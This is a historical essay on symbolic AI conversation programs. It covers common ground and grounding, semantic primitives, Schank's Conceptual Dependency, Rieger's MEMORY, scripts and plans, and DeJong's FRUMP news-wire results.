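# Semantic primitives, hand-coded knowledge and common ground in human-computer conversation

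## What a conversation program has to share with its user

From the late 1960s, researchers in artificial intelligence tried to make computers converse by writing down, in symbols, what a speaker understands. They translated sentences into a small set of basic meanings. Roger Schank represented events with about a dozen primitive acts. Researchers also added common-sense knowledge, which they wrote by hand or extracted from dictionaries, and had their programs keep a record of the assumptions that user and program shared. Some of these programs worked within narrow limits, but none could talk about whatever the user brought up.

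### Common ground

People in conversation rely on a lot of information that none of them states. Philosophers and linguists call it common ground, a term that seems to go back to lectures Paul Grice gave in 1967. The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines it as everything the members of a group think they know, believe, perceive or assume in common. For Clark, it underlies everything people do together. Tennis players have to assume that they share the rules and a commitment to the game, just as people talking have to assume that they share a language and a commitment to the conversation.

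For something to be common ground, two people must both know it, and each must know that the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with emails. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow, both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends them one joint email, her visit becomes common ground, and Fred can suggest to Barney that they meet her for lunch without first explaining that she will be in town.

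The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002), in an article also called *Common Ground*, starts from the individual speaker, who presupposes something by treating it as background that the other participants presuppose too. In the simplest case, common ground is common belief: everyone believes a thing, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Stalnaker allows common ground to differ from common belief, since people can adopt an assumption for the length of a conversation or keep up a pretence that all of them recognise.

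No program can store an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and Clark argues that no person does either. Four levels of the series require 30 propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for a group of ten. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a finite alternative, in which common ground rests on an event. Suppose Ken and Maggy agree aloud to meet at the British Museum at noon. Both know that they made the agreement, the agreement shows each of them that both know this, and it shows each of them that they expect to meet. Anyone who needs the further levels can work them out. A program can therefore replace the series with one entry marked "shared", stored with the utterance that put it there. Without the mark, the program couldn't distinguish common ground from facts that each side merely happens to know.

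Any such record is still one participant's view. In Stalnaker's terms, a speaker presupposes what they believe to be common belief. Two speakers can differ about this, and then at least one of them is wrong. The record also has to include things that nobody asserts. When Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport, her listeners normally add to the common ground that she has a sister.

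### Grounding

Common ground changes as people talk, and they have to make sure it changes on both sides. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this work grounding, the process by which participants try to reach a mutual belief that the listeners have understood the speaker well enough for current purposes. In their main example, taken from a recorded conversation, a man asks a woman, stumbling a little, whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Clark and Brennan argue that the man had only presented his question when he uttered it, and that the woman did not accept it until she began to answer.

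How much evidence people want varies. For most remarks, a nod or a relevant reply is enough, but in another of their examples, a listener repeats a book's identification number, "F six two", and waits for a "yes" before moving on.

In computing, "grounding" has a second meaning, which causes much confusion. *Building Common Ground in Dialogue*, a survey of research on dialogue systems by Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann, distinguishes communicative grounding, which adds to common ground through interaction, from symbol grounding, which links words to objects, images or documents. A robot that links the words "red folder" to a folder in a camera image has achieved symbol grounding, but it must still establish through conversation whether its user meant that folder.

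### The red folder

A short exchange gives an idea of what a program needs in order to take part. One person says, "Ann gave me the red folder." The other asks, "The one with the contracts?" The first replies, "No, she took that one back." To follow this, a program needs at least the following:

- Giving moves an object from one person to another, so the first speaker now has the red folder and Ann does not.
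- "The one" stands for a folder, and folders hold papers such as contracts.
- The question is a guess about which folder the speaker means. "No" rejects the guess and leaves Ann's gift untouched.
- "She" is Ann. "That one" is the folder with the contracts, so there are two folders.
- Ann can take back only something she had parted with, so the speaker had the contracts earlier and has lost them.
- Papers travel with their folder, and anyone who wants the contracts should now ask Ann.

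Some details are still unknown. The second folder may also be red, and nobody has said why Ann wanted it. People don't try to fill such gaps until they matter, and a program needs a way to do the same.

Clark divides common ground by its origin, and the list includes both kinds. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community. English speakers expect one another to know what a folder is, and doctors expect one another to know "aorta". Personal common ground comes from what particular people have experienced together, above all in conversation, and includes where Ann's folders are. Clark doubts that chatbots can get far with either kind. They have no personal history to draw on, and the only community they share with an English-speaking user is that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist has to wonder whether they can discuss quarks. A chatbot that discusses quarks fluently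 does not fully answer this objection, because the objection concerns what the physicist can assume before asking.

The builders of symbolic programs had to supply the communal part of common ground themselves, and they could get little of it from ordinary conversation. Anikina and colleagues note that people rarely state common-sense knowledge when they talk, because they assume that everyone has it.

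### Writing meaning in symbols

Symbolic representation means storing information as discrete expressions, such as has(speaker, folder-1), that a person can read and a program can manipulate by written rules. The expression stands for a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. Different sentences can convey the same proposition, as "Ann gave me the folder" and "I got the folder from Ann" do.

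A canonical form is a single representation that a system gives to all sentences with the same meaning. *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (Katz and Fodor, 1963) gives two such sentences, "The oculist examined me" and "The eye doctor examined me". If a program represents both in the same way, it can store one and answer a question that uses the words of the other.

An inference rule adds a new statement when certain other statements are present. For example, if X gives Y to Z, one such rule adds that Z has Y.

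A semantic primitive is a unit of meaning that the system leaves undefined and uses to build other meanings. For example, "give" and "take" can both be built from a primitive called TRANSFER, differing in who starts the transfer and who ends up with the object. Primitives are practical because one rule about possession after a TRANSFER covers every verb built on it.

### Meaning atoms before computers

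People hoped to find such units long before there were computers. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published a dissertation in 1666 in which he aimed, according to MacTutor's *Gottfried Wilhelm von Leibniz*, to reduce all reasoning to combinations of basic elements. In papers of 1678 and 1679, which Roger Ariew and Daniel Garber translated for Leibniz's *Philosophical Essays* (1989), he proposed a "universal characteristic" that would give every idea a number, so that people could settle disputes by arithmetic. He thought a few chosen people could finish the job in five years and deal with morals and metaphysics in two.

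Leibniz's notes show how the arithmetic would work. Each idea gets a positive and a negative number, and a compound idea gets the products of its parts' numbers. If "animal" is +13 −5 and "rational" is +8 −7, then "man", meaning rational animal, is +104 −35. "Every man is an animal" is true because 13 divides 104 and 5 divides 35. A statement is false because of its terms alone when a positive number on one side and a negative number on the other have a common divisor greater than 1. If "pious" is +10 −3 and "wretched" is +14 −5, then "a pious person is wretched" is false because 10 and 5 are both divisible by 5.

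Leibniz had made all these numbers up. He wrote that things were too complex for him to give the true ones until he had put the most general categories in order. Ariew and Garber report that he tried several such systems and eventually set the problems aside. By 1684, in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (2004 in Jonathan Bennett's version), he would not say whether human beings could ever analyse their notions into unanalysable ones. So he had rules that could check the form of an argument, but no primitive notions to apply them to. He also did not expect primitive notions to be enough by themselves. Louis Couturat's *The Logic of Leibniz* (2012 in English) describes the characteristic as inseparable from a planned encyclopedia of all human knowledge, which would begin from definitions of the primitive terms.

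Bertrand Russell looked for the simplest facts in eight London lectures, *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism* (1918), which developed ideas he said he had largely learnt from his former pupil Ludwig Wittgenstein. An atomic proposition ascribes a simple quality to a simple thing, or a simple relation to several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism*, Russell at times held a stronger version, in which every other truth follows in theory from the true atomic propositions, together with the fact that no other atomic propositions are true. Anyone who stores facts in a computer can add true atomic propositions a few at a time, but can hardly ever promise that the list is complete.

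Katz and Fodor introduced atomic concepts into linguistics in 1963, shortly before the first programs of this kind. They broke each sense of a word into "semantic markers", which stand for these concepts, and a "distinguisher", which holds whatever is peculiar to that sense. Their best-known entry, "bachelor", has four senses. One has the markers (Human) and (Male) and the distinguisher [who has never married]. The others are a young knight serving under another knight's banner, the holder of a first degree, and a young male fur seal without a mate in the breeding season.

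Rules then combine the entries and discard senses that do not fit. If the knight sense carries the marker (Young), the rules exclude it from "The old bachelor finally died." Markers also capture relations between words. The entries for "bride" and "groom" differ only in that the first has (Female) and the second has (Male). However, "bachelor" makes the method look more widely applicable than it is. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, pointed out that the word has an explicit definition and that the overwhelming majority of general names have none.

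The knowledge that Katz and Fodor left out of their theory matters as much for conversation programs as what they included. A shop that sells alligator shoes sells shoes made from alligators, while a shop that sells horse shoes sells shoes for horses. To tell the two meanings apart, a reader needs to know something that isn't in a dictionary entry, that horses wear shoes and alligators do not. Katz and Fodor turned the problem into a party game in which one player names a fact, however obscure, and the others invent an ambiguous sentence that the fact resolves. The game worked so reliably that they concluded that practically any item of knowledge about the world could bear on the meaning of some sentence. They saw "no serious possibility" of systematising everything that speakers know, so they excluded such knowledge from their theory. Linguists could do without it, but a program that has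 to answer a user in the shop needs it.

### From sentence to shared record

The conversation programs joined the atoms to the knowledge that Katz and Fodor had excluded. In outline, a program turns a sentence into atoms, applies inference rules to the atoms, draws on stored knowledge for whatever the sentence leaves out, and enters the results in a record of what is shared. The last step follows Stalnaker, on whose account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* puts it, an assertion adds its content to the common ground once the other participants accept it. In a simplified notation, the red-folder exchange would go through like this:

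| Step | "Ann gave me the red folder." | "No, she took that one back." |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to atoms | TRANSFER of folder-1 from Ann to speaker | TRANSFER of folder-2 from speaker to Ann |
| Inferences | Speaker has folder-1; Ann does not | Ann has folder-2; speaker had it before |
| Stored knowledge | Folders hold papers | Papers move with their folder, so Ann has the contracts |
| Shared record | On hold, because the listener has asked which folder | Two folders; speaker has folder-1; Ann has the contracts, unless the listener objects |

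A mistake in one row of the table affects the rows below it. If the program wrongly takes "that one" to mean the red folder, it applies every later rule correctly but to the wrong object, and its record shows that Ann has the red folder while the user is holding it.

This design failed in the sense that it led to no general conversational system, one that can follow its user onto any subject. That criticism doesn't apply to narrow systems. Katz and Fodor themselves allowed that a limited theory of how circumstances fix meaning was possible if it put strong limits on the facts it could represent, and a program with a single task has such limits built in. Record-keeping also worked, at least in some programs. Di Maro's *Computational Grounding* describes a dialogue system that Antonio Roque and David Traum presented in 2009. The system distinguished material it had only presented to the user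 from material the user had acknowledged, repeated back or gone on to use, and it chose its next utterance based on that distinction.

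## Turning sentences into a dozen primitive acts

Roger Schank and his students at Stanford wanted a computer to understand English well enough to take part in a dialogue. From about 1969 they developed Conceptual Dependency, a notation for meaning. *Conceptual Dependency and Its Descendants* (Lytinen, 1992) describes the two assumptions it rests on. The first is that every meaning has a canonical form, so all sentences with the same meaning are represented the same way. The second is that a sentence's representation includes whatever a reader would infer from it, along with what it states. Making these inferences requires rules, which are easier to write because each meaning has only one form.

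### Why words cannot be the elements

Schank (1975), in *The Primitive ACTs of Conceptual Dependency*, based his case for a canonical form on how memory must work. People can say the same thing in many ways. If listeners stored each remark as they heard it, they would have to keep checking whether a new remark repeated an old one in other words. Schank found this implausible and concluded that people more likely convert what they hear into one standard form and store that.

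Such a form can't be made of words, because it has to be unambiguous and give each meaning only one expression. Many words have several senses, and different words overlap in meaning. Schank pointed to memory experiments in which people confuse sentences because they remember only the gist. The experiments support less than he needed, because they show that people forget the wording but don't show what they remember in its place.

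Grammar is also a poor guide to which words name actions. "Danger", "endanger" and "dangerous" all involve the same idea, that something may happen which leaves somebody physically worse off. "Endanger" therefore doesn't name an action, even though it is a verb. In "The bees endangered Bill", the bees do something unspecified that may harm Bill. Schank (1973), in *The Fourteen Primitive Actions and Their Inferences*, treated "John hurt Mary" in the same way, as John doing something that caused Mary to end up hurt. He represented the unknown action with a dummy, DO, which is useful in conversation because a program that finds a DO can ask what the action was.

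### The acts and their slots

An event in this notation consists of an actor, an act and the slots that belong to the act. Schank's 1975 list contains these acts:

| Act | What happens | Main slots | Verbs that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATRANS | Possession, ownership or control passes to someone | actor, object, from, to | give, take |
| PTRANS | An object changes place | actor, object, from, to | go, fly |
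| PROPEL | Someone applies force to an object | actor, object, direction | push, kick |
| MTRANS | Information passes between people or within a mind | actor, information, from, to | tell, see, remember |
| MBUILD | Someone makes a new thought from old ones | actor, inputs, new thought | imagine, consider |
| INGEST | An animal takes something into its body | actor, object, direction | eat, breathe |
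| EXPEL | An animal pushes something out of its body | actor, object, direction | spit, cry |
| MOVE | Someone moves a part of the body | actor, body part, direction | touch, kiss |
| GRASP | Someone takes hold of an object | actor, object | grab |
| ATTEND | Someone points a sense organ at something | actor, sense organ, target | look, listen |
| SPEAK | Someone makes sounds | actor, sounds | say |

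Every act also has an instrument slot, which holds another act that the actor uses to carry out the first. The last five acts in the table serve mainly as instruments.

Each slot accepts only certain fillers. For PTRANS, Lytinen lists an animate actor, a physical object, and locations for the origin and destination. A slot exists even when the sentence doesn't mention its filler, so the program can detect that something is missing. One filler can also occupy two slots. In "John went to New York", John is both the actor and the object of a PTRANS, because his own location changes.

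### Encoding "give" and "buy"

Conceptual Dependency turns "Ann gave me the red folder" into an ATRANS:

1. "Gave" selects ATRANS, with Ann as the actor. A giver also parts with something, so Ann fills the "from" slot too.
2. "Me" puts the speaker in the "to" slot. "Red" becomes a property of the folder, and the past tense becomes a mark on the act.
3. The object of an ATRANS is strictly a relation to a thing. People can give away the Empire State Building without moving it, and someone who "gives" a friend a car has most likely handed over only its use. For the folder, possession is the cautious choice.
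4. The instrument is probably that Ann moved the hand holding the folder towards the speaker. But she may only have said "you can have it", and then the speaker picked it up.

In a simplified version of Schank's notation, the result is:

    Ann <=> ATRANS <-- possession of folder-1 <-- from Ann, to speaker (past)

"I got the red folder from Ann" produces the same line. "She took that one back" produces an ATRANS of the other folder, with the speaker in the "from" slot and Ann as both actor and recipient.

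The instrument slot holds another act, which has an instrument of its own. Schank followed one chain from giving a book to moving a hand, then to moving muscles, then to thinking about moving the muscles. He saw that no diagram could be complete, and he drew only as much of the chain as he needed.

"Buy" breaks down into two acts that cause each other. If the speaker bought the folder from Ann, the speaker ATRANSes money to Ann and Ann ATRANSes the folder to the speaker. Schank offered this as a solution to a problem that Jerrold Katz had raised, that it would be arbitrary to define "buy" in terms of "sell" or the reverse. Defining both verbs by the two transfers avoids that choice. At one point Schank distinguished the verbs by having the payment cause the handover in "buy" and the handover cause the payment in "sell". When each act causes the other, the two sentences have the same representation,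 and the program no longer records which verb the speaker chose.

The same method works on whole sentences. "John prevented Bill from eating the apple by hitting him" and "Bill couldn't eat the apple because John hit him" both translate into the same representation, in which John's blow makes Bill unable to INGEST the apple. By 1973 the Stanford group had a running program that parsed a sentence into acts and then found paraphrases of it with different verbs and syntax.

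### What the encoding loses

A program works out what the bees did to Bill by searching its memory for harmful things that bees do, and it finds stinging. But "sting" is a word, so it has to be broken down, and Schank asked whether "bite" would have done just as well. He granted that the two differ slightly, strictly speaking, but held that they are synonyms "to the average user". Breaking the word down gives an act by the bees that leaves Bill hurt.

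If a user then asked such a program whether the bees had bitten Bill, it would presumably answer yes, though many English speakers would say no. The notation can express the difference. "Kick", for example, is a PROPEL whose instrument is moving a foot, and "sting" could specify a stinger in the same way. But each distinction restored this way makes the canonical form less useful. Once "sting" and "bite" have different representations, the program needs another rule to recognise when a speaker is using them interchangeably.

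Schank admitted such losses in 1973. His small dictionary of verbs encodes "beg" and "ask" identically, though he said that in actual use he would add a note that begging demeans the beggar. He also wrote that "kiss" is really more than moving one's lips towards somebody.

### Riesbeck's analyser

Christopher Riesbeck wrote the program that turned English sentences into these structures. His *Computational Understanding* (1975) describes it as a simple monitor plus a lexicon. The monitor reads a sentence word by word from left to right and looks up each word in the lexicon. An entry contains what he called expectations, each a test paired with a small program to run if the test succeeds. Nouns mostly contribute features, such as being a medicine, while verbs contribute skeleton structures whose empty slots become goals for the rest of the sentence to satisfy.

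"Take" shows why the tests are necessary. After "John took", the analyser has an actor but can't yet know the act, so it waits with its tests ready:

- In "John took an aspirin", the test for a medicine succeeds. The act is INGEST, with John as actor and the aspirin as object.
- In "John took a beating", the object turns out to be an action. The analyser builds neither an INGEST nor an ATRANS but a causal structure, roughly that somebody did something which left John hurt. John is no longer the actor.
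- In "John took the folder", neither special test succeeds, and the analyser settles on ATRANS.

The three sentences have the same grammar, so a parser that used only grammar would treat them alike. Riesbeck's method also handled ungrammatical input, as long as the meanings fitted together.

But a test that only checks for medicine would give the wrong meaning for "Ann took the aspirin back to the shop", so somebody has to think of and write further tests for "take". In 1974 the dictionary had 300 to 400 words, about 100 of them verbs.

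### One rule per act

Schank expected this labour to reduce the number of inference rules, because one rule could serve many verbs. For example, after an MTRANS the information is probably in the receiver's long-term memory, whether that person saw, heard or read it. If each verb or act needed five rules (an invented figure), a program would need 500 rules for Riesbeck's 100 verbs, but only 55 for the eleven acts.

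Schank used an informal check, the BUT test, to decide whether a rule belonged. "John told Mary that Sam was tall, but he didn't believe it" makes sense and overturns an expectation, so telling carries the inference that the teller believes what he says. "John told Mary that Sam was tall, but he never considered whether Sam was tall" sounds ridiculous, because one must have something in mind to tell it. Schank therefore considered having it in mind part of the meaning of "tell".

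The savings were smaller than the example of seeing and hearing suggests. A program can infer from INGEST that the food no longer exists in its usual form, and that the eater is better nourished if it was edible. But other inferences depend on what a person swallows. Liquor makes people drunk, candy is bad for teeth and the right medicine cures the sick. Schank stored this knowledge with the objects, in lists he described as very long. He wrote in 1973 that encoding "kiss" as a MOVE doesn't simplify the problem of inference "one bit", and added that most inferences are of this kind. His dictionary also encodes many verbs, including "comfort", "fix", "kill" and "punish", as a DO with a result, and a program can infer almost nothing from a DO alone.

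Schank added an act to his list if it carried inferences that no existing act supplied, and removed one when he found that another act covered its inferences. The changes in his list partly follow this test. In 1973 he had fourteen acts, including LOOK-AT, LISTEN-TO and SMELL, and he remarked that these three had no inferences of their own beyond the MTRANS they probably served. By 1975 ATTEND had replaced all three, but he kept SPEAK, even though it also had no inferences of its own beyond the MTRANS it probably served.

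The count was never quite settled:

- Schank, Goldman and colleagues (1972), in *Primitive Concepts Underlying Verbs of Thought*, argued that there were only three mental acts. The list of 1973 has three, and CONC, for thinking about something, had gone by 1975.
- The title of the 1973 paper gives fourteen acts, but the introduction to its dictionary gives sixteen.
- In 1975 Schank wrote that there were twelve and listed eleven. Then he introduced a new one, PLAN, for choosing the steps towards a goal.

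These changes show how much Schank left to judgement, but they don't refute the theory, since he claimed only that the order of magnitude was right. He conceded in 1973 that the approach was "basically intuitive" and gave no rigorous procedure for choosing acts. The later test isn't rigorous either, because its result depends on which inferences the researcher has thought to write down. "Kiss" supports many inferences that MOVE does not, so if the test is applied literally, it should be an act.

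By 1975, according to Schank, people accepted primitive acts in principle but were uneasy about his set. They asked whether it had to be so small, whether a program had to break down every word every time, and what he would do with "drive" and "dance". He replied that he had never aimed for a small set but had happened on one that had so far been adequate in the domains he tried. He agreed that a program that stores "John drives a red car" can answer "Who drives a red car?" without breaking anything down, but it cannot answer "Who parked that car over there?" He also claimed that translating a sentence into acts was no harder than parsing its grammar.

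He partly conceded the objection about "drive", saying that such words have no simple meaning in the notation. "Drive" has a core, PTRANS by means of PROPEL, and a script around it, which is a stored sequence that holds the everyday knowledge about driving. This answers the objection by moving most of what people know about driving out of the acts and into the script.

### MEMORY and its sixteen kinds of inference

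Riesbeck's analyser was one of three programs that made up MARGIE, a system that took in English, drew inferences and replied in English. Neil Goldman wrote the generator, which turned acts back into sentences. Charles Rieger wrote MEMORY, which drew the inferences, and described it in his Stanford thesis, *Conceptual Memory* (Rieger, 1974). MEMORY started with about 300 stored structures and 50 to 60 small programs containing knowledge of the world.

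MEMORY drew inferences as a reflex. Rieger did not have it look for anything in particular. Each incoming statement set off every inference that applied to it, each result set off more, and the program watched for places where two lines of inference met. Rieger's *Understanding by Conceptual Inference* (1975) sorts the inferences into sixteen classes. Here are nine of them, with examples from his two works:

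| Class | Statement | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | John was driving home. He hit Bill's cat. | He hit it with a car. |
| Resultative | Mary hit Pete with a rock. | Pete is probably hurt. |
| Causative | Bill was angry at Mary. | Mary may have done something to him. |
| Motivational | Andy blew on the hot meat. | Andy may have wanted it cooler. |
| Enabling | John saw Mary yesterday. | They were in the same area. |
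| Action prediction | John wants some nails. | He may try to get some. |
| Function | Bill wants a book. | He probably wants to read it. |
| Normative | Does Mary own a book? | Probably, since people normally do. |
| Utterance intent | I can't get the lid off this jar. | The speaker wants it off. |

The other seven cover matters such as how long a state lasts, what other people know, and why someone might step in to stop an action.

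MEMORY could produce good results when its lines of inference met. Rieger gave it two statements, first that Bill took Mary's book away from her, and then that Mary kissed John because he hit Bill. MEMORY inferred from the first that Mary was angry with Bill. It inferred from the blow that Bill was hurt, that this pleased Mary, and that she therefore felt warmly towards John. It also inferred from the kiss that Mary felt warmly towards John. MEMORY merged the two lines at this shared statement and could then explain the "because".

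Another trace begins with "John was unable to get an aspirin". MEMORY inferred that John had wanted one, that he had wanted to swallow it to feel better, and that he must be unwell. It could then generate the question of what had made him sick, as a person might. It also inferred that, because swallowing an aspirin destroys it, John might have wanted the aspirin to cease to exist. Rieger hoped the part of the program that evaluated inferences would demote that one.

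MEMORY had no means of choosing what to say. Left to itself, Rieger wrote, it produced a "rambling, stream-of-consciousness monologue". For "John told Mary that Bill wants a book", he prints twelve responses, including "A book about what?", "Mary might give Bill a book" and "John and Mary may have been together recently". He selected the responses in his examples by hand, and he touched up input and output where the other two programs lacked the vocabulary. This limits how much credit the program deserves for his most impressive dialogue, in which a user mentions John's sick wife and the program replies that it thought John was single, then concludes that the user must mean John Smith rather than John Jones. Conversation needs this kind of repair to common ground, and MEMORY did have a mechanism for revising its choice between two people of the same name, but Rieger, not the program, chose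 which remark to make.

### The menu and the fish

Rieger expected that with all its inference classes running, MEMORY would draw 500 or 1,000 inferences from each utterance. Such a run often took five to ten minutes, and a bug usually stopped it, so he normally switched most of the classes off.

Suppose that every statement leads to five new ones. (The five is illustrative; Rieger gives no such average.) The first round of inference yields 5 new statements, the second 25, the third 125 and the fourth 625, for a total of 780. With a branching factor of *b*, round *d* yields *b* to the power *d* new statements. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and it gets worse as the program's knowledge improves, because each added rule tends to raise *b*.

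The attraction of Rieger's design was that it could search from both ends of a chain of inferences. At the same rate, a chain of six inferences takes 19,530 statements to find from one end, but only 310 if the program works three rounds inward from each end. The program needs both ends to save this work, however, and when MEMORY expanded a sentence, the sentence that would explain it might not have arrived yet.

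Lytinen illustrates the difficulty with two sentences: "John picked up the menu. He decided on the fish." A reader connects them at once. But people pick things up for many reasons, and the second sentence could as easily have been "He swatted a fly", "He found his fork" or "He read it". A program that expands the first sentence without direction has to consider the menu as a weapon, as an obstacle and as something to read, and work out the consequences of each, though only one of these leads to the fish.

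According to Lytinen, MEMORY had no information about which of these inferences were more common than others. That is slightly unfair, because Rieger did give objects normal functions, and the normal function of printed matter was to be read. MEMORY could have inferred that John wanted to read the menu. But it had no way to identify choosing a meal as the thing to expect among everything that might follow.

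MEMORY's rule for cutting off inferences could even eliminate the right one. The program gave each inference a strength, for how likely it was, and a significance, and stopped pursuing it when their product was below 0.25. Where the program could judge how normal an inference was, significance was 1 minus its normality, because Rieger reasoned that normal things seldom lead to interesting discoveries. With invented values, if "John wants to read the menu" has strength 0.9 and normality 0.8, the product is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the program drops the inference. If "John wants to swat a fly" has strength 0.4 and normality 0.2, the product is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the program keeps pursuing it. An inference that matched something already in memory was exempt, but that doesn't help here, because the fish hasn't been mentioned yet when John picks up the menu.

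Rieger saw the number of inferences as "the essence of the theory". He compared MEMORY to a brain, where a wave of 1,000 inferences among more than ten billion nodes might be insignificant, and he hoped to spread the work over several small computers running in parallel. He also wanted a mechanism for forgetting inferences that had led nowhere. He was right that slowness was partly a matter of hardware. If each statement produces five new ones, a machine a million times faster can complete about eight more rounds of inference in the same time. But it then has to find the few statements that matter among far more candidates. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson responded with scripts, which supplied the likely inferences for a familiar situation in advance, so that a program processing a restaurant story could infer that the customer would order.

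## Scripts, plans and the growth of the vocabulary

In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) described scripts as prepackaged chains of causes. People go through some sequences of events so often that they leave out most of the links when they talk about them. A listener who hears that John went into a restaurant knows from having been to restaurants that he will pay, although no rule about movement implies it.

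### The restaurant script

The standard example is a meal out. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, set out the restaurant script in plain English and applied it to a very short story, in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. The right-hand column shows some of what the script adds:

| Part of the script | Contents | What it adds to the story |
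|---|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner | John is the customer, and somebody served him |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip | The food is lasagna, and there was a bill |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money | John was hungry and could pay |
| Scenes | Entering, ordering, eating, exiting | John sat down, read a menu and ate the lasagna |
| Results | The customer has less money and is no longer hungry; the owner has more money | John is full and a little poorer |

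The word "restaurant" activates the whole script, and the details of the story then fill its roles and props. This lets a program answer "Did John eat?" although the story never mentions eating. The program can also interpret a later mention of "the waitress", even though the story has not introduced her, because the script already includes her role.

Scripts are still built from the primitive acts of Conceptual Dependency. In the entering scene of the restaurant script, as Lytinen reproduces it, the customer moves into the restaurant (PTRANS), looks at the tables (ATTEND), decides where to sit (MBUILD), goes to a table (PTRANS) and sits down (MOVE). The program connects picking up a menu with deciding on the fish by finding both events in the script and copying out the steps between them.

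Meals vary, so a script has alternative tracks. Customers in a fast-food restaurant pay before they sit down, while those in a coffee shop pay at the end. A track can also branch. In the coffee-shop track, the cook may tell the waiter that the kitchen doesn't have what the customer ordered. The customer then either orders something else or leaves without paying. If the lasagna has run out and John leaves, a program that follows the second branch won't infer that he ate or paid.

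But somebody has to foresee and write each branch. Suppose the ceiling falls in while John is waiting, and the next sentence is "He left". The script has no branch for this. A program that skipped the sentence about the ceiling would treat John's leaving as the normal ending and infer that he had eaten his lasagna and paid for it. Human readers pay special attention to such sentences. In one experiment by Bower and colleagues, people remembered events that interfered with a character's goal better than they remembered the script's routine actions.

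### Goals and plans for stories without a script

Many stories have no script at all. In one of Lytinen's examples, Willa is hungry and picks up the Michelin guide. Readers see why, but looking up restaurants in a guide is hardly common enough to have a script of its own. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, proposed plans to deal with novel situations of this kind. To describe plans they needed a vocabulary of goals, which they sorted by the inferences each kind allows:

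- Satisfaction goals come back regularly, such as hunger and sleep.
- Enjoyment goals include travel and exercise.
- Achievement goals include skills and possessions.
- Instrumental goals arise on the way to other goals.
- Delta goals also serve other goals, but each has a standard set of plans. They include getting to know a fact, getting control of an object and getting to a place.

The plans for a delta goal include asking, threatening and appealing to a relationship, such as that between parent and child. There are also named plans, which are more general than scripts. The plan USE, for using any object, has five steps: find out where it is, go to it, get control of it, prepare it and do what it is for.

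A program can explain Willa's behaviour with these pieces. Hunger is a satisfaction goal, and eating in a restaurant is a way to satisfy it. To use a restaurant, she first has to know where one is. The Michelin guide contains that information, so she wants to use it. USE requires her to get control of the guide, which she does by picking it up.

Two programs at Yale, where Schank now worked, tested these ideas. Richard Cullingford's SAM applied scripts, and Robert Wilensky's PAM applied plans and goals. Wilensky also wrote rules for goals that conflict. In one of his stories, John wants to watch football, Mary wants to watch the Bolshoi ballet, and John fetches an old television from the attic. The rule that explains this applies when people compete for an object that they need at the same time and can use without destroying. If one of them tries to get another object of the same kind, the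 program infers that the purpose is to end the competition. The rule would also cover two people who need one typewriter, but not two people who want one sandwich, because eating the sandwich destroys it.

SAM and PAM were designed to understand each sentence of a story completely before going on to the next. In *Reading with a Purpose*, Lebowitz compared this to how someone reads when expecting a detailed test. He called both programs relatively fragile because they needed a complex dictionary entry for every word that might appear and extensive knowledge of the scripts or plans involved.

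Within those limits they did well. In *Benchmarking Text Understanding Systems to Human Performance*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (1990) gave more than 300 American school students passages that six such systems had read, with the questions that the systems had answered. SAM scored 6 points out of 6 on its passage, and PAM scored 7 out of 8. The best readers among the students, who read at college level on a standard test, averaged 5.73 and 6.76. However, each program had only one passage, with three questions for SAM and four for PAM, and Butler and colleagues took both passages and questions from what the programs could already handle. The scores therefore show how deeply the programs could understand a prepared text, but not how often they would succeed on a new one. Blind tests in the 1990s measured how well later systems handled new texts.

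### FRUMP on the news wire

Gerald DeJong connected FRUMP to the United Press International (UPI) news wire, so that it processed new stories that he had not seen beforehand. In *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (1979), he complained that most language programs worked on little beyond their own examples. According to DeJong, their builders claimed that a practical version needed only more words and more knowledge of the world, but none of them had produced one. He considered this a failure of theory, since a design that nobody could extend was probably wrong.

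His solution was to have FRUMP read less closely. It used "sketchy scripts", each containing only the main events of a situation. Once it had chosen a script, it predicted what the story would probably mention and searched the text for that, skipping words missing from its vocabulary. For an earthquake, it looked for the place, the magnitude, the damage and the casualties. It correctly summarized a UPI story about a tremor in Greece, giving the magnitude as 6.3 and the number of people hurt as three, though neither number was in the article's first sentence. FRUMP could also produce its summaries in French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, because it generated them from the conceptual representation rather than from the English words.

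On 5 April 1979 DeJong ran FRUMP on the wire for 24 hours. The stories of that day divide up as follows:

| Stories | Number |
|---|---|
| Not news articles | 100 |
| News that did not follow any script-like pattern | 147 |
| News that followed such a pattern, but FRUMP had no script for it | 92 |
| FRUMP had the script but did not fully understand the story | 18 |
| Understood correctly | 11 |
| Total | 368 |

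FRUMP thus understood 3 per cent of everything on the wire, and 38 per cent of the stories for which it had a script. DeJong thought it had done quite well on a bad day. Usually about half the stories suited scripts, and FRUMP got about 10 per cent of the total right.

The breakdown also shows how much FRUMP could have improved. Its 48 sketchy scripts covered 29 of the 268 news articles, or 11 per cent, and it could not have exceeded that figure even with a perfect parser and a complete dictionary. If DeJong had written a script for every situation that had a pattern, it could have reached 45 per cent. No program that relied on scripts alone could have handled the other 55 per cent.

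Apart from the 11 successes, DeJong counted 24 errors. FRUMP skipped 13 stories for which it had the right script, and got a detail wrong in two. The other nine were false alarms, in which it treated a story as understood when it had misread it. DeJong traced 11 of the errors to missing words, nine to missing scripts, two to complex syntax, one to a badly written script and one to a list of names that FRUMP did not recognise as a group.

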